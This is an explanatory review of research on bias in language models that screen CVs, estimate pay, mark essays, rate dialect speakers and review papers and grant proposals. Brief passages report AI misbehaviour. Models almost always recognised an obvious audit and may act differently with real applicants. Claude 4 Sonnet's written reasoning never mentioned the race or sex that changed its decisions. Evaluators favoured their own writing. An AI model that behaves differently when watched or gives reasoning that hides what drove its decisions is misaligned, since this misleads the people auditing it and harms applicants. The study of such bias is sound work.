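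The same gap can mean different things depending on how many applicants a model advances. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced 91% of profiles, rejecting roughly 8% of white applicants and 10% of Black applicants. Claude 3 Haiku advanced only 25%. Its gap of 5.80 points means it advanced about 28% of women and 22% of men, an impact ratio of about 0.8.

Names can affect individual decisions even when the overall gap is near zero. GPT-oss-120b gave the two applicants different answers in 2,803 of the 24,024 racial pairs, or 11.7%, but 1,382 of those decisions favoured the white applicant and 1,421 the Black one. Some of these differences may be random, since hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at the setting meant to prevent it. Either way, the differences were not due to the applicants' qualifications.

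Two details in the paper need checking. Gao and colleagues date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025. The earlier date fits Claude 3.5 Haiku, so either the date or the name is wrong. GPT-oss-120b also answered yes for 13% of profiles in the race test but 45% in the gender test, although both tests used the same postings and prompt. Gao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

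### One-word answers and realistic prompts

The models in this experiment had to answer with one word, and the researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the GPT-5 model. The prompts gave the company, job title, location and posting date, but not the full job description. Most of the models were also small or cheap versions, so the results may not hold for developers' best models.

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) shows that adding realistic details about a company to a hiring prompt can introduce racial and gender bias. When given simple prompts that included an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed almost no racial or gender gap. The researchers then added a company's name, location and description of its culture. With details about Meta and a yes-or-no answer, GPT-4o (2024), Claude 4 Sonnet (2025) and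 Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) favoured Black applicants by 6 to 9 percentage points. Across all models and settings, gaps reached 12 points, and any bias favoured Black or female applicants.

The researchers suspected that Meta's use of phrases like "people from all backgrounds" caused the racial gap, but removing them made little difference. Asking the models to reason in writing before answering removed the gap. It returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) instead of Claude 4 Sonnet because the newer model rejected nearly everyone.

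So we can't tell whether the gaps Gao and colleagues found would grow or shrink if the models could reason. A model's reasoning may not help a recruiter spot bias. In one test, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed, and its written reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

### Did post-training cause the reversal?

The explanation Gao and colleagues suggest is that pretraining gave models a preference for white applicants and post-training reversed it in some of them. The claim about post-training has better support.

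If the first were generally true, base models should favour white and male applicants. Some do favour white applicants, but many of the base models discussed earlier leaned slightly the other way. When Gadhia and colleagues had the base version of Olmo 3 7B (2025) write about workers in 84 occupations, women made up a larger share of its workers than they do in American labour statistics for nearly every occupation.

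Post-training had a large effect in Wang and colleagues' experiment, but a small and uneven one in Bone and colleagues' experiment. About half of the shift towards women that Bone and colleagues found came from one model, Nemotron Nano 3 (2025), whose preference for women grew from 3.3 to 9.8 points. Post-training can push a model in this direction, but it doesn't always do so.

The timing of the change is also less clear than the table suggests, because the table contains only one model from 2023 and another from that year already showed the supposedly newer bias. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 kinds of decision, including job offers, loans and visas. When the prompt stated a person's race and sex, the model was more likely to decide in favour of women and non-white people. The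 effect was smaller when only a name indicated race and sex, and for Black people it was no longer significant.

Experiments on GPT-3.5 have given contradictory results. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) reports that JobFair, an earlier benchmark that used real anonymised résumés, found GPT-3.5 biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction. Gao and colleagues found it biased against women. The two experiments used different prompts and materials, and may have used different versions of the model. The direction of the bias may depend on the wording of the task and of the job advertisement.

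A preference for Black or female applicants is an "overcorrection" only if it results from an attempt to remove the opposite bias. That is a reasonable guess for a model such as Granite 4 (2025), which went from disfavouring Black applicants by 6.5 points to favouring them by 1.0 after post-training. It is a poor description of a model whose base version already had the preference. Developers need this distinction to know what to fix, but it makes no difference to a rejected applicant, who has still received a different result from an equally qualified person.

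### Choosing between a man and a woman

Gender gaps can be larger when models compare candidates directly. In *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, Rozado (2026) gave 22 models a job description and two CVs for the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The models included GPT-4o (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (2025). Each pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time, so that any differences between the CVs would cancel out.

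The models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases. All 22 favoured women overall. Together they favoured women in 69 of the 70 professions, and the result for carpenters was too close to call. The preference was stronger in professions that employ more women, so an old stereotype seems to persist within the overall preference. Stating the candidate's sex as well as the name raised women's share to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with "Candidate A" and "Candidate B" and balanced the labels between men and women, the gap disappeared.

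The same models then rated the CVs one at a time from 1 to 10. Women scored higher on average, but by less than a tenth of a standard deviation, and no single model showed a significant difference. An employer who tested the models only by comparing scores would probably have concluded that they treated men and women alike.

LLMs wrote the CVs and job descriptions, and the two candidates were usually similar in quality. Both factors probably make irrelevant cues more influential than they would be in a typical pile of applications. The conditions are closer to a final shortlist, where candidates are often hard to tell apart.

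### The order of the candidates

Every model favoured women, but the position of a CV in the prompt had a bigger effect than the candidate's sex. The first candidate won 63.5% of Rozado's comparisons, and 21 of the 22 models favoured whoever came first. Every pair appeared in both orders, so we can work out that a woman won about 70% of the time when she came first and about 43% when she came second.

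Newer models can have the opposite bias, favoring résumés that come later. All four models that Roy and colleagues tested picked the stronger résumé more often when it came second. The difference was largest for Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which both picked the stronger résumé less than half the time when it came first. With four résumés in the prompt, the strongest was most likely to be picked if it came last.

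Longer lists may make the problem worse. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) tested models on general tasks with up to 160 options and found that the preference for early options grew as the list got longer. The preference remained when the researchers numbered the options in reverse, which suggests that position mattered more than the number. Nobody has shown that the same happens with 160 CVs, but it could affect a tool that puts a whole applicant pool into one prompt.

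The order of the marking criteria can affect which answer scores highest. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes a test in which models scored the same answers against the same criteria in different orders. Changing the order changed which answer came top for 15% to 41% of prompts.

Order effects can also make a demographic bias seem larger or smaller than it is. Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their main analysis in advance, then sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five models. None of the 36 planned demographic comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing, while the advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. But the models nearly always identified an obvious audit as an audit, so they may treat real applicants differently.

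### Pay estimates for the same résumé

A model can favour women in decisions about interviews and men in decisions about pay. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions of each résumé had the same work history, education and skills, but differed in the name, title, pronouns and some of the words describing the applicant. For example, a male version might describe a "technical lead" and the matching female version a "people manager".

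Five mostly older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini (2024), assessed every version twice, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior HR expert with fairness training. In both roles, every model gave the male versions a higher average salary, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The expert role narrowed the gap in some cases and widened it in others. Differences between racial groups were much less consistent. In the ordinary recruiter role, 19 of 30 racial comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5 and none were for Llama.

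To separate the effect of the name from that of the wording, Keita and colleagues swapped the names on 300 of the résumés, so that male names went with female descriptions and vice versa. GPT-3.5 was no longer available, so they used the other four models. In the recruiter role, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in every model except GPT-4o-mini. In the expert role, they raised it only in Llama, by 2.0%. The male descriptions raised the estimate in all four models and both roles. Part of the original gap therefore came from words such as "technical", which an employer might reasonably consider relevant to pay.

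The models also suggested jobs for each applicant. The first job on the list was managerial more often for men than for women, by 0.5 to 2.0 percentage points. The lists for men and women also had few exact titles in common, but this is weaker evidence of bias because, in a small check on GPT-4o-mini, two answers to an identical prompt overlapped no more than the answers for a man and a woman.

These results do not contradict Rozado's, because the models were asked a different question. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found both patterns in one set of experiments, in which models were more likely to hire women but recommended lower pay for them.

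### Age and disability

Most of the research is on race and gender. However, Keita and colleagues cite a review of field experiments published between 2005 and 2020, which found that human employers discriminated against disabled and older applicants at least as severely as against ethnic minorities.

The evidence on age is more consistent in direction than the evidence on race, at least when models choose between people. All ten post-trained models in Bone and colleagues' experiment favoured younger applicants. Tamkin and colleagues studied a broader set of decisions and found that Claude 2.0 was less likely to decide in favour of people over 60.

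This is consistent with the higher scores that GPT-4o mini (2024) gave older applicants in the study by Guilbeault and colleagues. Those applicants tended to have more experience, whereas Bone and colleagues changed the graduation year and kept the other qualifications the same. A model may therefore reward experience and still penalise age, and which effect is larger will depend on what the CV shows.

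Asking a model for its opinion of older workers is a poor substitute for testing its decisions. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten models whether organisations benefit more from hiring younger or older workers, and nine favoured older workers. The effects were generally small, but in the opposite direction from the choices models made between actual profiles.

The few available results on disability agree. Like Wang and colleagues, Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, found a penalty for disabled candidates. They gave models candidates who were identical except for their answer to the disability question that many application forms include. The models consistently favoured those who said they had no disability, even over those who preferred not to answer. Applicants therefore can't avoid the penalty by declining to answer, but employers can prevent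 it by keeping the answer out of the prompt.

Candidates may also mention a disability elsewhere in the application. Wilson and Caliskan describe an earlier experiment in which ChatGPT ranked résumés with a disability-related award highest in only 25% of cases. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) says that disability bias remains underexamined. "Disability" covers many different conditions, so a model that treats wheelchair users fairly may not treat people with a history of mental illness fairly.

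### Choosing a tool when the results disagree

An employer can't predict a tool's bias from the year its model came out, or assume that it will resemble human bias. OpenAI's small models favoured white applicants in 2023 and Black applicants in 2024, and showed no clear gap in 2026. A supplier's bias result is therefore useful only if the supplier identifies the exact model tested, and it may no longer hold once the supplier changes models.

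A bias test also has to match the way the employer will use the tool. A test of individual scores reveals little about a feature that picks the better of two candidates, and neither kind of test reveals much about suggested salaries. An employer that can run only one test before buying a tool that compares candidates should probably check whether swapping the order of the CVs changes the result. This test needs no assumptions about names or identity, and in Rozado's experiment the order of the CVs mattered about twice as much as the candidate's sex.

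Adding points for the group that seems to be disadvantaged is risky when the direction of the bias is uncertain. For example, an employer who had read that models favour white men might add points to Black women's scores, but if the employer's model already favoured Black women, this would increase the bias.

Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out within a single tool, as they did across the employers that Kline and colleagues studied. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of Indian surnames associated with disadvantaged castes, but individual scores sometimes differed sharply. On one weakened IT résumé, GPT-OSS-120B (2025) gave "Pooja Nadar" 55 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, and other examples went the opposite way, so it is not evidence of caste bias. But the cut-off that best matched this model's own decisions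 was 73, so only Pooja Duraisamy would have been shortlisted.

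## Bias through writing style and other indirect signals

A proxy can change an application's score even when the application gives no name, sex or ethnicity. For example, an accountant's résumé may say that she speaks Tamil. If the model learned in training to link Tamil to an ethnic group and that group to a stereotype, her score may change. The model may also link a feature such as slang directly to poor work. These changes matter most to applicants close to the cut-off.

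It is hard to tell from a score which kind of link the model made. The applicant loses out either way, but an instruction to ignore ethnicity could help only with the first kind.

### Anonymised résumés in Singapore

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) studied the signals that remain in a résumé after an employer removes names and contact details. They collected 100 Singaporean job advertisements, none of which asked for a particular language or ethnicity, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) write one résumé for each. They then made 40 versions of each résumé that differed only in an added section listing languages, school or university activities, volunteering and hobbies. There were five versions for each combination of two sexes and four ethnic groups (Chinese, Malay, Indian and white). One of the Malay men, for example, practised the martial art silat and helped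 with crowd control at a mosque.

When the researchers asked models to guess an applicant's ethnicity or sex, the models were nearly always right, with F1 scores (where 1 is perfect) between 0.93 and 1.00 for ethnicity and between 0.91 and 0.98 for sex. Gemini 3 Flash (2025) could identify ethnicity from languages alone, but not sex. Its score for sex was 0.47 with only the languages, 0.77 with activities added, 0.86 with volunteering and 0.98 with hobbies. Because several weak clues can add up to a strong one, deleting the most obvious clue may not be enough to hide an applicant's group.

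The researchers then had 18 models compare each résumé with the version that lacked the extra section. In the 50 jobs that neither sex dominates, the Chinese versions won 64.8% of the time, the white versions 60.8%, the Malay versions 59.3% and the Indian versions 58.0%. The extra section helped all four groups, but some more than others. When split by sex into eight groups, Chinese men had an average rank of 1.3, and Indian men and women each had an average rank of about 6.6. When the models scored résumés one at a time, Chinese men still ranked highest, and Malay women ranked lowest. These ranks exaggerate the differences, because a group can come last in most models by only a few percentage points.

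The cues also differ in how often they mention leadership roles. In the paper's full list, seven of the ten Chinese versions include a title such as captain, president or lead, compared with four of the white versions, one of the Indian versions and none of the Malay versions. An employer might reasonably value such titles, and ranking the groups by number of titles roughly matches the models' preferences. Part of the gap may therefore be due to the titles rather than ethnicity.

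A smaller experiment by Tan and colleagues avoids this problem because the versions differed only in the line about languages. The Chinese version still won most often in all four models they tested. The gap between the best and worst groups was 13.3 percentage points for GPT-5 mini (2025) but only 0.8 points for Mistral Small 3.2 (2025). This is better evidence that a proxy can affect decisions, and it shows how much the effect depends on the model.

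### Style in marked work

Unlike hobbies on a résumé, style can't be left out of written work. Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026), in *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether style affects marks when the content is the same. They wrote good answers to 20 mathematics questions, 20 programming questions and 20 essay questions on social topics. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammar and spelling errors, once in informal language (one algebra answer ended "and boom x = 4") and once imitating the phrasing of a non-native speaker.

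Jadhav and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B (both 2024) mark all the answers on a scale of 1 to 10. They instructed the models to judge only whether the content was correct, and not to take off marks for grammar, style or non-standard English. The table shows how many points essays lost on average when the researchers changed the style.

| Change to the essay | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
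|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar and spelling errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

All six of these penalties were statistically significant, but only one of the twelve results for mathematics and programming was. In that case, Qwen took an average of 0.40 points off mathematics answers with non-native phrasing. A school that checked its marking tool only on mathematics would therefore probably miss the bias in essays.

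The bias persisted despite the instruction to ignore style, and the researchers conclude that careful prompting is not enough. But every prompt contained the instruction, so we can't tell whether it reduced the penalties.

The essay penalties may also partly reflect real differences in content. Rewriting an essay in slang can remove a qualification or the link between two points, and such losses are harder to spot than a changed answer to a maths problem. The researchers wrote and scored the answers themselves, and no independent marker checked that the rewrites kept each argument intact.

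### Dialect

*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) was the first paper to show that dialect alone can change how a language model judges a person. The researchers adapted the matched guise technique from linguistics, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and say what they think of each speaker. They gave the models one text in African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream") and another in standard American English ("I am so happy"), using prompts that never mentioned race.

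The researchers tested 12 versions of five models released between 2019 and 2023, including GPT-4. The older models associated African American English with words such as "lazy" and "stupid". All the models matched its speakers to less prestigious jobs. They associated it most with jobs such as cook and guard, and least with jobs that required a degree, such as psychologist and professor. Texts with errors, or in other dialects such as Appalachian English, did not produce the same pattern, so the models were not simply reacting to unusual English.

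When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the adjectives the models associated most strongly with the group were all positive. Training on human feedback seems to have changed what the models wrote about the group but not their associations with its dialect. An audit that only mentions race openly could therefore miss bias triggered by dialect.

Newer models show similar bias in German. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) paired 350 Wikipedia passages in seven dialects, including Bavarian and Low German, with standard German translations. In one task, a model had to describe the two writers and then decide which should apply for which job, such as farmworker or psychiatrist. GPT-5 mini (2025) gave the dialect writer the job that needed less education about 95% of the time.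 Because this was a forced choice, it is hard to tell from the figure how many points a dialect writer would lose in ordinary scoring.

Bui and colleagues also changed about half the words in standard German texts to garble them, and found that models generally linked dialect with negative traits more strongly than they did the garbled text. The larger model in a family was more biased than the smaller one in all 22 job and lifestyle comparisons where the difference was significant, so using a larger model may make the problem worse.

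Naming the dialect in the prompt usually increased the bias, whereas in the earlier study, naming African Americans had hidden it. This may be because developers train models to avoid negative statements about races but pay less attention to dialects.

As with age and sex, the bias can grow when a model compares people directly. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. Each pair expressed the same thing in African American English and standard English. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini (all 2024) gave the African American English versions worse ratings on most traits, and the gaps were generally larger when both tweets were in the same prompt. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was about 50% larger with both tweets in the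 prompt. Other versions of Llama did not consistently show this increase.

Few people write a cover letter in dialect. But employers also use transcripts of recorded interviews, chat messages and sometimes social media posts, where dialect is much more likely to appear.

### Applications written by AI

Many applicants now use an LLM to write their applications, and this can affect their scores too. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) used 2,245 human-written résumés from before LLMs were widely used. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé, based on the rest of its text. An evaluator then compared two summaries of the same person and chose the stronger.

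The larger models strongly preferred their own summaries to the human ones. After the researchers adjusted for features such as length, tone and word choice, the bias ranged from 67% to 82%, measured as the chance that a model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the human one. GPT-4o (2024) had a bias of 82%, so it would pick its own summary about 91% of the time. Better writing does not fully explain this, because GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 (2024) and Llama 3.3 70B (2024) tended to choose their own summaries even where human judges preferred the human-written ones.

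In a simulation with ten résumés and four interview places, résumés with a summary by the evaluating model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than those with human-written summaries, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Xu and colleagues describe this as the benefit of using the same model as the employer, but the simulation included no summaries by other models, so some of the benefit may come from using any capable model. In a direct comparison, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own.

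In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when every applicant uses AI. For each of ten jobs, eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates, and nine of the models also scored the applications. The letters from two small models that run on an ordinary laptop, Llama 3.1 8B (2024) and DeepSeek-R1 8B (2025), did worst. When the evaluators also saw the CV, these letters won 36% and 42% of their comparisons with other models' letters, while letters from Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) won 56%.

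With the CV, the largest average gain for any writer fell from 0.45 points to 0.12 on a scale from 1 to 10. Models also varied in how much they favoured their own writing. DeepSeek V4 Flash (2026) gave its own letters an extra 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) gave its own no extra points.

To test whether this could change a shortlist, Pagan and colleagues gave letters written by one model to the 25 stronger candidates for each job and letters written by another model to the 25 weaker candidates. In the worst combination, about two of the stronger 25 lost their places because of the choice of model. Roughly another two would have lost their places even if everyone had used the same model, because adding a letter changes some scores. Real applicants would rarely divide between models so unfavourably, so two is close to a worst case for the average evaluator.

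People who write their own applications are the most likely to lose out. The researchers also expect poorer applicants to lose out, because they may be limited to free models that run on their own computers. But several companies offer free access to much larger models online, which weakens that argument. AI could even help some applicants, such as by removing the non-native phrasing that lowered essay scores by up to 1.35 points in the marking experiment. An employer would find it hard to tell who is losing out, because it usually doesn't know which tool, if any, an applicant used.

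Measurable features of the writing explained almost all of the differences between the models' letters. Evaluators gave higher scores to letters that were easy to read and close in meaning to the job advertisement and the CV. These qualities might be signs of a good letter, but no human recruiters rated the letters to check.

### Where a criterion ends and a proxy begins

It is fair to judge language when the work depends on it. If a school's marking scheme gives two of ten points for formal English, an essay full of slang might deserve to lose 1.9 points. In the marking experiment, the same loss was unfair because the instructions gave no points for style. An evaluator can't settle this by itself, so the school or employer has to decide what counts before looking at any scores.

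Even a legitimate criterion should affect only the quality it measures. A company hiring someone to write formal reports can ask for standard English, but it shouldn't score an applicant lower on intelligence because of their dialect, as the models did with the tweets. As with the trucking company's strength test, the standard should also be no higher than the job needs. An applicant for warehouse supervisor who can write clear instructions shouldn't get extra points for more elegant prose.

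Changing the job and seeing whether the penalty changes is one way to look for a proxy. If a model deducts the same amount for informal English whether the job is copywriting or welding, it probably isn't responding to what the job needs. In the Singapore study, Chinese versions came first and white versions second in male-dominated, female-dominated and mixed occupations, which counts against the idea that the cues suited certain jobs.

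That check is not conclusive, though. About three-quarters of Singapore's residents are Chinese, so Mandarin could be useful with customers or colleagues in many occupations, even if the advertisement doesn't mention it. An employer should give points for Mandarin only if it needs the language, and should then say so in the advertisement and give the points to everyone who speaks it, including Malay and Indian applicants.

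Models can also penalise cautious wording. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), they consistently gave lower ratings to hedged interview answers, even though the content was the same. Confidence may matter in a sales job, but an engineer who says "I think the valve failed first" may be describing the evidence accurately. A tool that rewards certainty would favour a less careful colleague.

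In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash (both 2024) score anonymised interview transcripts from 100 job seekers in India and 100 in the UK and Ireland. The Indian transcripts received lower scores, even after the researchers adjusted for features such as sentence length and variety of vocabulary. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to suggest a different sex, caste or region made no significant difference to the scores.

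This could be bias against Indian ways of speaking English, but the two groups also differed in other ways. All the Indian participants were students aged 18 to 23, while half of the other group were 30 or older and may have had more work experience to talk about. Everyone in the other group also spoke English as a first language. To separate style from experience, Rao and colleagues would have needed to score the same answers in both styles.

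## Bias in judging research papers and grant proposals

An author's name can affect how an AI evaluator judges research, as it can with a CV. So can the author's university, seniority, publication record and subject. These aren't protected attributes, but each can act as a proxy for one. For example, a professor is usually older than a student, and a university in Lagos suggests that the author is Nigerian.

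### Experts who disagree

Journals and funders have no agreed right answers to check an evaluator against. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) measured how much academic reviewers agreed about 2,267 proposals to two UK research councils. The average rank correlation between two reviewers was 0.24, where 1 means they ranked the proposals in the same order and 0 means their rankings were unrelated. Funding panel members agreed more, at 0.38, but they had seen the reviewers' scores before giving their own.

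Waiting for the results of the research wouldn't show whether a proposal deserved funding. A funder may have been right to back a vaccine project even if the researchers later had to abandon it because of an unexpected side effect.

A paired test avoids this problem, because the same paper should get the same score under any university's name, whatever its quality. Grant proposals are more complicated because reviewers also have to judge the applicant. The UK councils ask whether the team has the experience to do the work, so a good track record can fairly raise a proposal's score, though it is a much weaker reason to raise the score of a finished paper.

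### Swedish fellowships in the 1990s

The best-known evidence of bias in human reviewing comes from the Swedish Medical Research Council. *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997) examined the scores of 62 men and 52 women who applied for 20 fellowships. The council refused to release the scores until a court ruled that they were public documents.

Five reviewers gave each applicant up to 4 points each for competence, methodology and relevance, and the council multiplied the three scores together. Women averaged 5% to 10% less than men on each criterion. Multiplying the scores compounded these gaps, so women's average final score was 19% lower than men's, at 13.8 compared with 17.0. Sixteen men and four women won fellowships.

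To find out whether the men had published more, Wennerås and Wold added up each applicant's papers, weighting each paper by its journal's impact factor (the average number of citations per paper in a year). Among applicants with equal totals, men still received 0.21 more points for competence. To make up the difference, a woman needed 64 extra impact points, while the average applicant had 40 in total. Those 64 points are equivalent to about three more papers in *Nature* or *Science*.

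The figure of 64 impact points is so high partly because the reviewers gave little weight to publications. Each impact point added only 0.0033 to the competence score. When Wennerås and Wold counted only the applicant's first-author papers, each impact point added more and the figure fell to 25. The penalty hardly changed between their three main analyses, ranging from 0.21 to 0.24 competence points.

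Personal ties affected scores about as much as the applicant's sex did. Applicants with a connection to a committee member received an extra 0.22 points, even though the council barred that member from scoring them.

This was not a paired test, so a difference between the men and women that the analysis left out could explain part of the gap. The Irish Times' *Bias against women forced Swedes to revise criteria for research positions* reported that the council still drastically changed its criteria in response to the finding.

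### The same paper from different institutions

In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) ran a paired test on 252 papers submitted to the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference had accepted half the papers and rejected the rest. Nine models from 2024 and early 2025 reviewed each paper and gave it a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

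Each prompt named a single author. In half the versions of a paper, the author worked at one of eight highly ranked institutions, such as MIT or Tsinghua University, and in the other half at one of eight lower-ranked ones, such as Savannah State University or the University of Gondar in Ethiopia. Every institution appeared once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The researchers compared each of the 16 versions with a highly ranked institution to each of the 16 with a lower-ranked one.

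Most comparisons were ties, but when the scores differed, the stronger institution usually received the higher one. This pattern was clearest in Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite (2025). On accepted papers, it scored the stronger institution higher in 25.2% of comparisons and the weaker one higher in 7.4%.

The author's name changed with the institution's country, so changing a paper's affiliation from MIT to Gondar also changed the author's name from an American one to an Ethiopian one. Some of the preference may therefore be about nationality or ethnicity, but that can't explain all of it. In every model, each of the eight stronger institutions won a larger share of its comparisons than any of the eight weaker ones, even when both were in the same country and appeared with the same names, like the Technical University of Munich and the University of Rostock.

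Some reviews mentioned the institution openly. Gemini wrote that Savannah State "raises a flag for potential lack of resources and expertise". QwQ 32B called an author's affiliation with Carnegie Mellon a good sign. On another paper, QwQ wrote that Savannah State might not be a top institution but that this shouldn't affect the review. It gave the paper 7 with Savannah State's name on it and 8 with Tsinghua's.

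### Printed scores and soft ratings

A whole-number score hides small preferences. Suppose a model gives a paper a 60% chance of scoring 6 and a 40% chance of scoring 7 when it is attributed to MIT, but a 70% chance of 6 and a 30% chance of 7 when it is attributed to the University of Gondar. The model prints the most likely score, 6, both times. The soft rating, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, is 6.4 for MIT and 6.3 for Gondar.

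Macharla Vasu and colleagues calculated soft ratings for the seven models whose probabilities they could see. The table shows the percentage of comparisons on accepted papers in which each side scored higher. The rest were ties.

| Model | Printed: stronger institution | Printed: weaker institution | Soft: stronger institution | Soft: weaker institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 68.6 | 26.6 |
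| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.5 | 2.0 | 52.1 | 35.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7 | 1.1 | 56.8 | 27.7 |
| Mistral Small | 14.0 | 5.5 | 65.3 | 29.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 8B | 13.6 | 9.5 | 52.8 | 44.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | 12.8 | 9.4 | 53.0 | 44.1 |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7 | 9.8 | 49.8 | 29.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2 | 7.4 | not available | not available |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3 | 6.2 | not available | not available |

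For Ministral 8B (2024), the stronger institution's share of wins rises from 4.3% in the printed scores to 68.6% in the soft ratings. The researchers suggest that post-training may have hidden a strong preference without removing it. Rounding is a simpler explanation, because the soft ratings mainly broke ties. Excluding ties, the stronger institution won 74% of Ministral's comparisons by printed score and 72% by soft rating, so the preference was about equally strong in both. By this measure, only the two Llama models, of the seven models, leaned further towards the stronger institution in their soft ratings than in their printed scores.

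A win also doesn't show how large the lead was. The researchers rounded soft ratings to two decimal places, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of a whole point.

The effect of a hidden preference depends on how people use the scores. An editor who reads Ministral's printed scores would rarely see a paper score higher because of its address. If a conference ranked thousands of papers by soft rating, the address would determine the order of papers that otherwise tie. Averaging many repeated scores would have the same effect, because the average comes close to the soft rating.

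### Changed decisions and career records

To test whether affiliation could change a decision, Macharla Vasu and colleagues set a cut-off for each of four models, based on the conference's acceptance rate and the model's scores when the prompt named no author. Adding any institution changed some decisions in both directions, so the effect of an institution's strength has to be judged by comparing strong and weak institutions. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite changed 17.5% of acceptances to rejections when the author came from a weaker institution, compared with 10.3% for a stronger one. It changed 10.3% of rejections to acceptances for a weaker institution and 16.7% for a stronger one. In the other three models, the differences between strong and weak institutions were about 2 to 6 percentage points.

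Publication records had a larger effect than affiliation in some models. GPT-4o mini (2024) gave a paper a higher score in 35% to 52% of comparisons when its author had 100 publications at top venues instead of none, and a lower score in less than 2%. The effect was much smaller for Ministral 8B, which gave the well-published author a higher score in 6% to 11% of comparisons. The study's text gives a figure of at least 20% to 50% for every model, but its detailed results contradict this. Few real authors differ by 100 publications at top venues, so ordinary differences probably matter less.

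Author seniority also raised scores. Gemini scored a paper higher in 40% to 48% of comparisons when the author was a senior principal investigator instead of an undergraduate. For Llama 3.1 70B (2024), the range was only 2% to 10%. Score differences between male and female authors were smaller and went in both directions.

### Prestige without a change of country

Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, kept nationality out of the comparison. They paired Harvard and Stanford with two less prestigious public universities in the same states, Bridgewater State and California State University, Stanislaus, and used the same 40 names at all four. GPT-4o mini (2024) judged ten recent papers from *PNAS*, a leading multidisciplinary journal. Five prompts covered an editor's score and decision, and a reviewer's score, comments and recommendation. They ran each prompt 50 times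 for every combination of paper, name and university, and for anonymous versions of the papers, which produced 402,500 responses in total.

A less prestigious university lowered the editor's score by about 1.0% and the reviewer's by about 0.6%. It raised the share of reviewers' recommendations to reject from 6.7% to 7.2%. Average differences by sex and race were 0.3% or less.

Some of the more detailed results could be chance findings, because an analysis of dozens of subgroups nearly always produces a few. Howell and colleagues therefore applied the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The penalty in editors' scores remained statistically significant in all three fields, at 0.5% in the physical sciences, 1.1% in the biological sciences and 1.7% in the social sciences. The penalty in reviewers' scores remained significant only in the physical sciences.

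A difference in recommendations to reject also held up. Relative to men, women fared 1.6 percentage points worse at less prestigious universities than at prestigious ones. The gap between men and women was not significant at either kind of university alone, so the evidence supports only a difference between the two kinds. An apparent disadvantage for Black authors at prestigious universities did not hold up.

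The 402,500 responses give precise results for these ten papers but are much weaker evidence of how the model would treat other papers. All ten had already passed peer review at a selective journal, so few were borderline. As editor, the model rejected about 10% of submissions, almost regardless of the author. This would be consistent with the model nearly always rejecting one of the ten papers and almost never rejecting the others. Howell and colleagues expect prestige to matter more for weaker papers, which is plausible but untested here.

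Even with the names deleted, GPT-4o mini could identify who really wrote six of the ten papers, probably from earlier drafts and press coverage in its training data. The researchers had to alter titles and abstracts until it no longer could.

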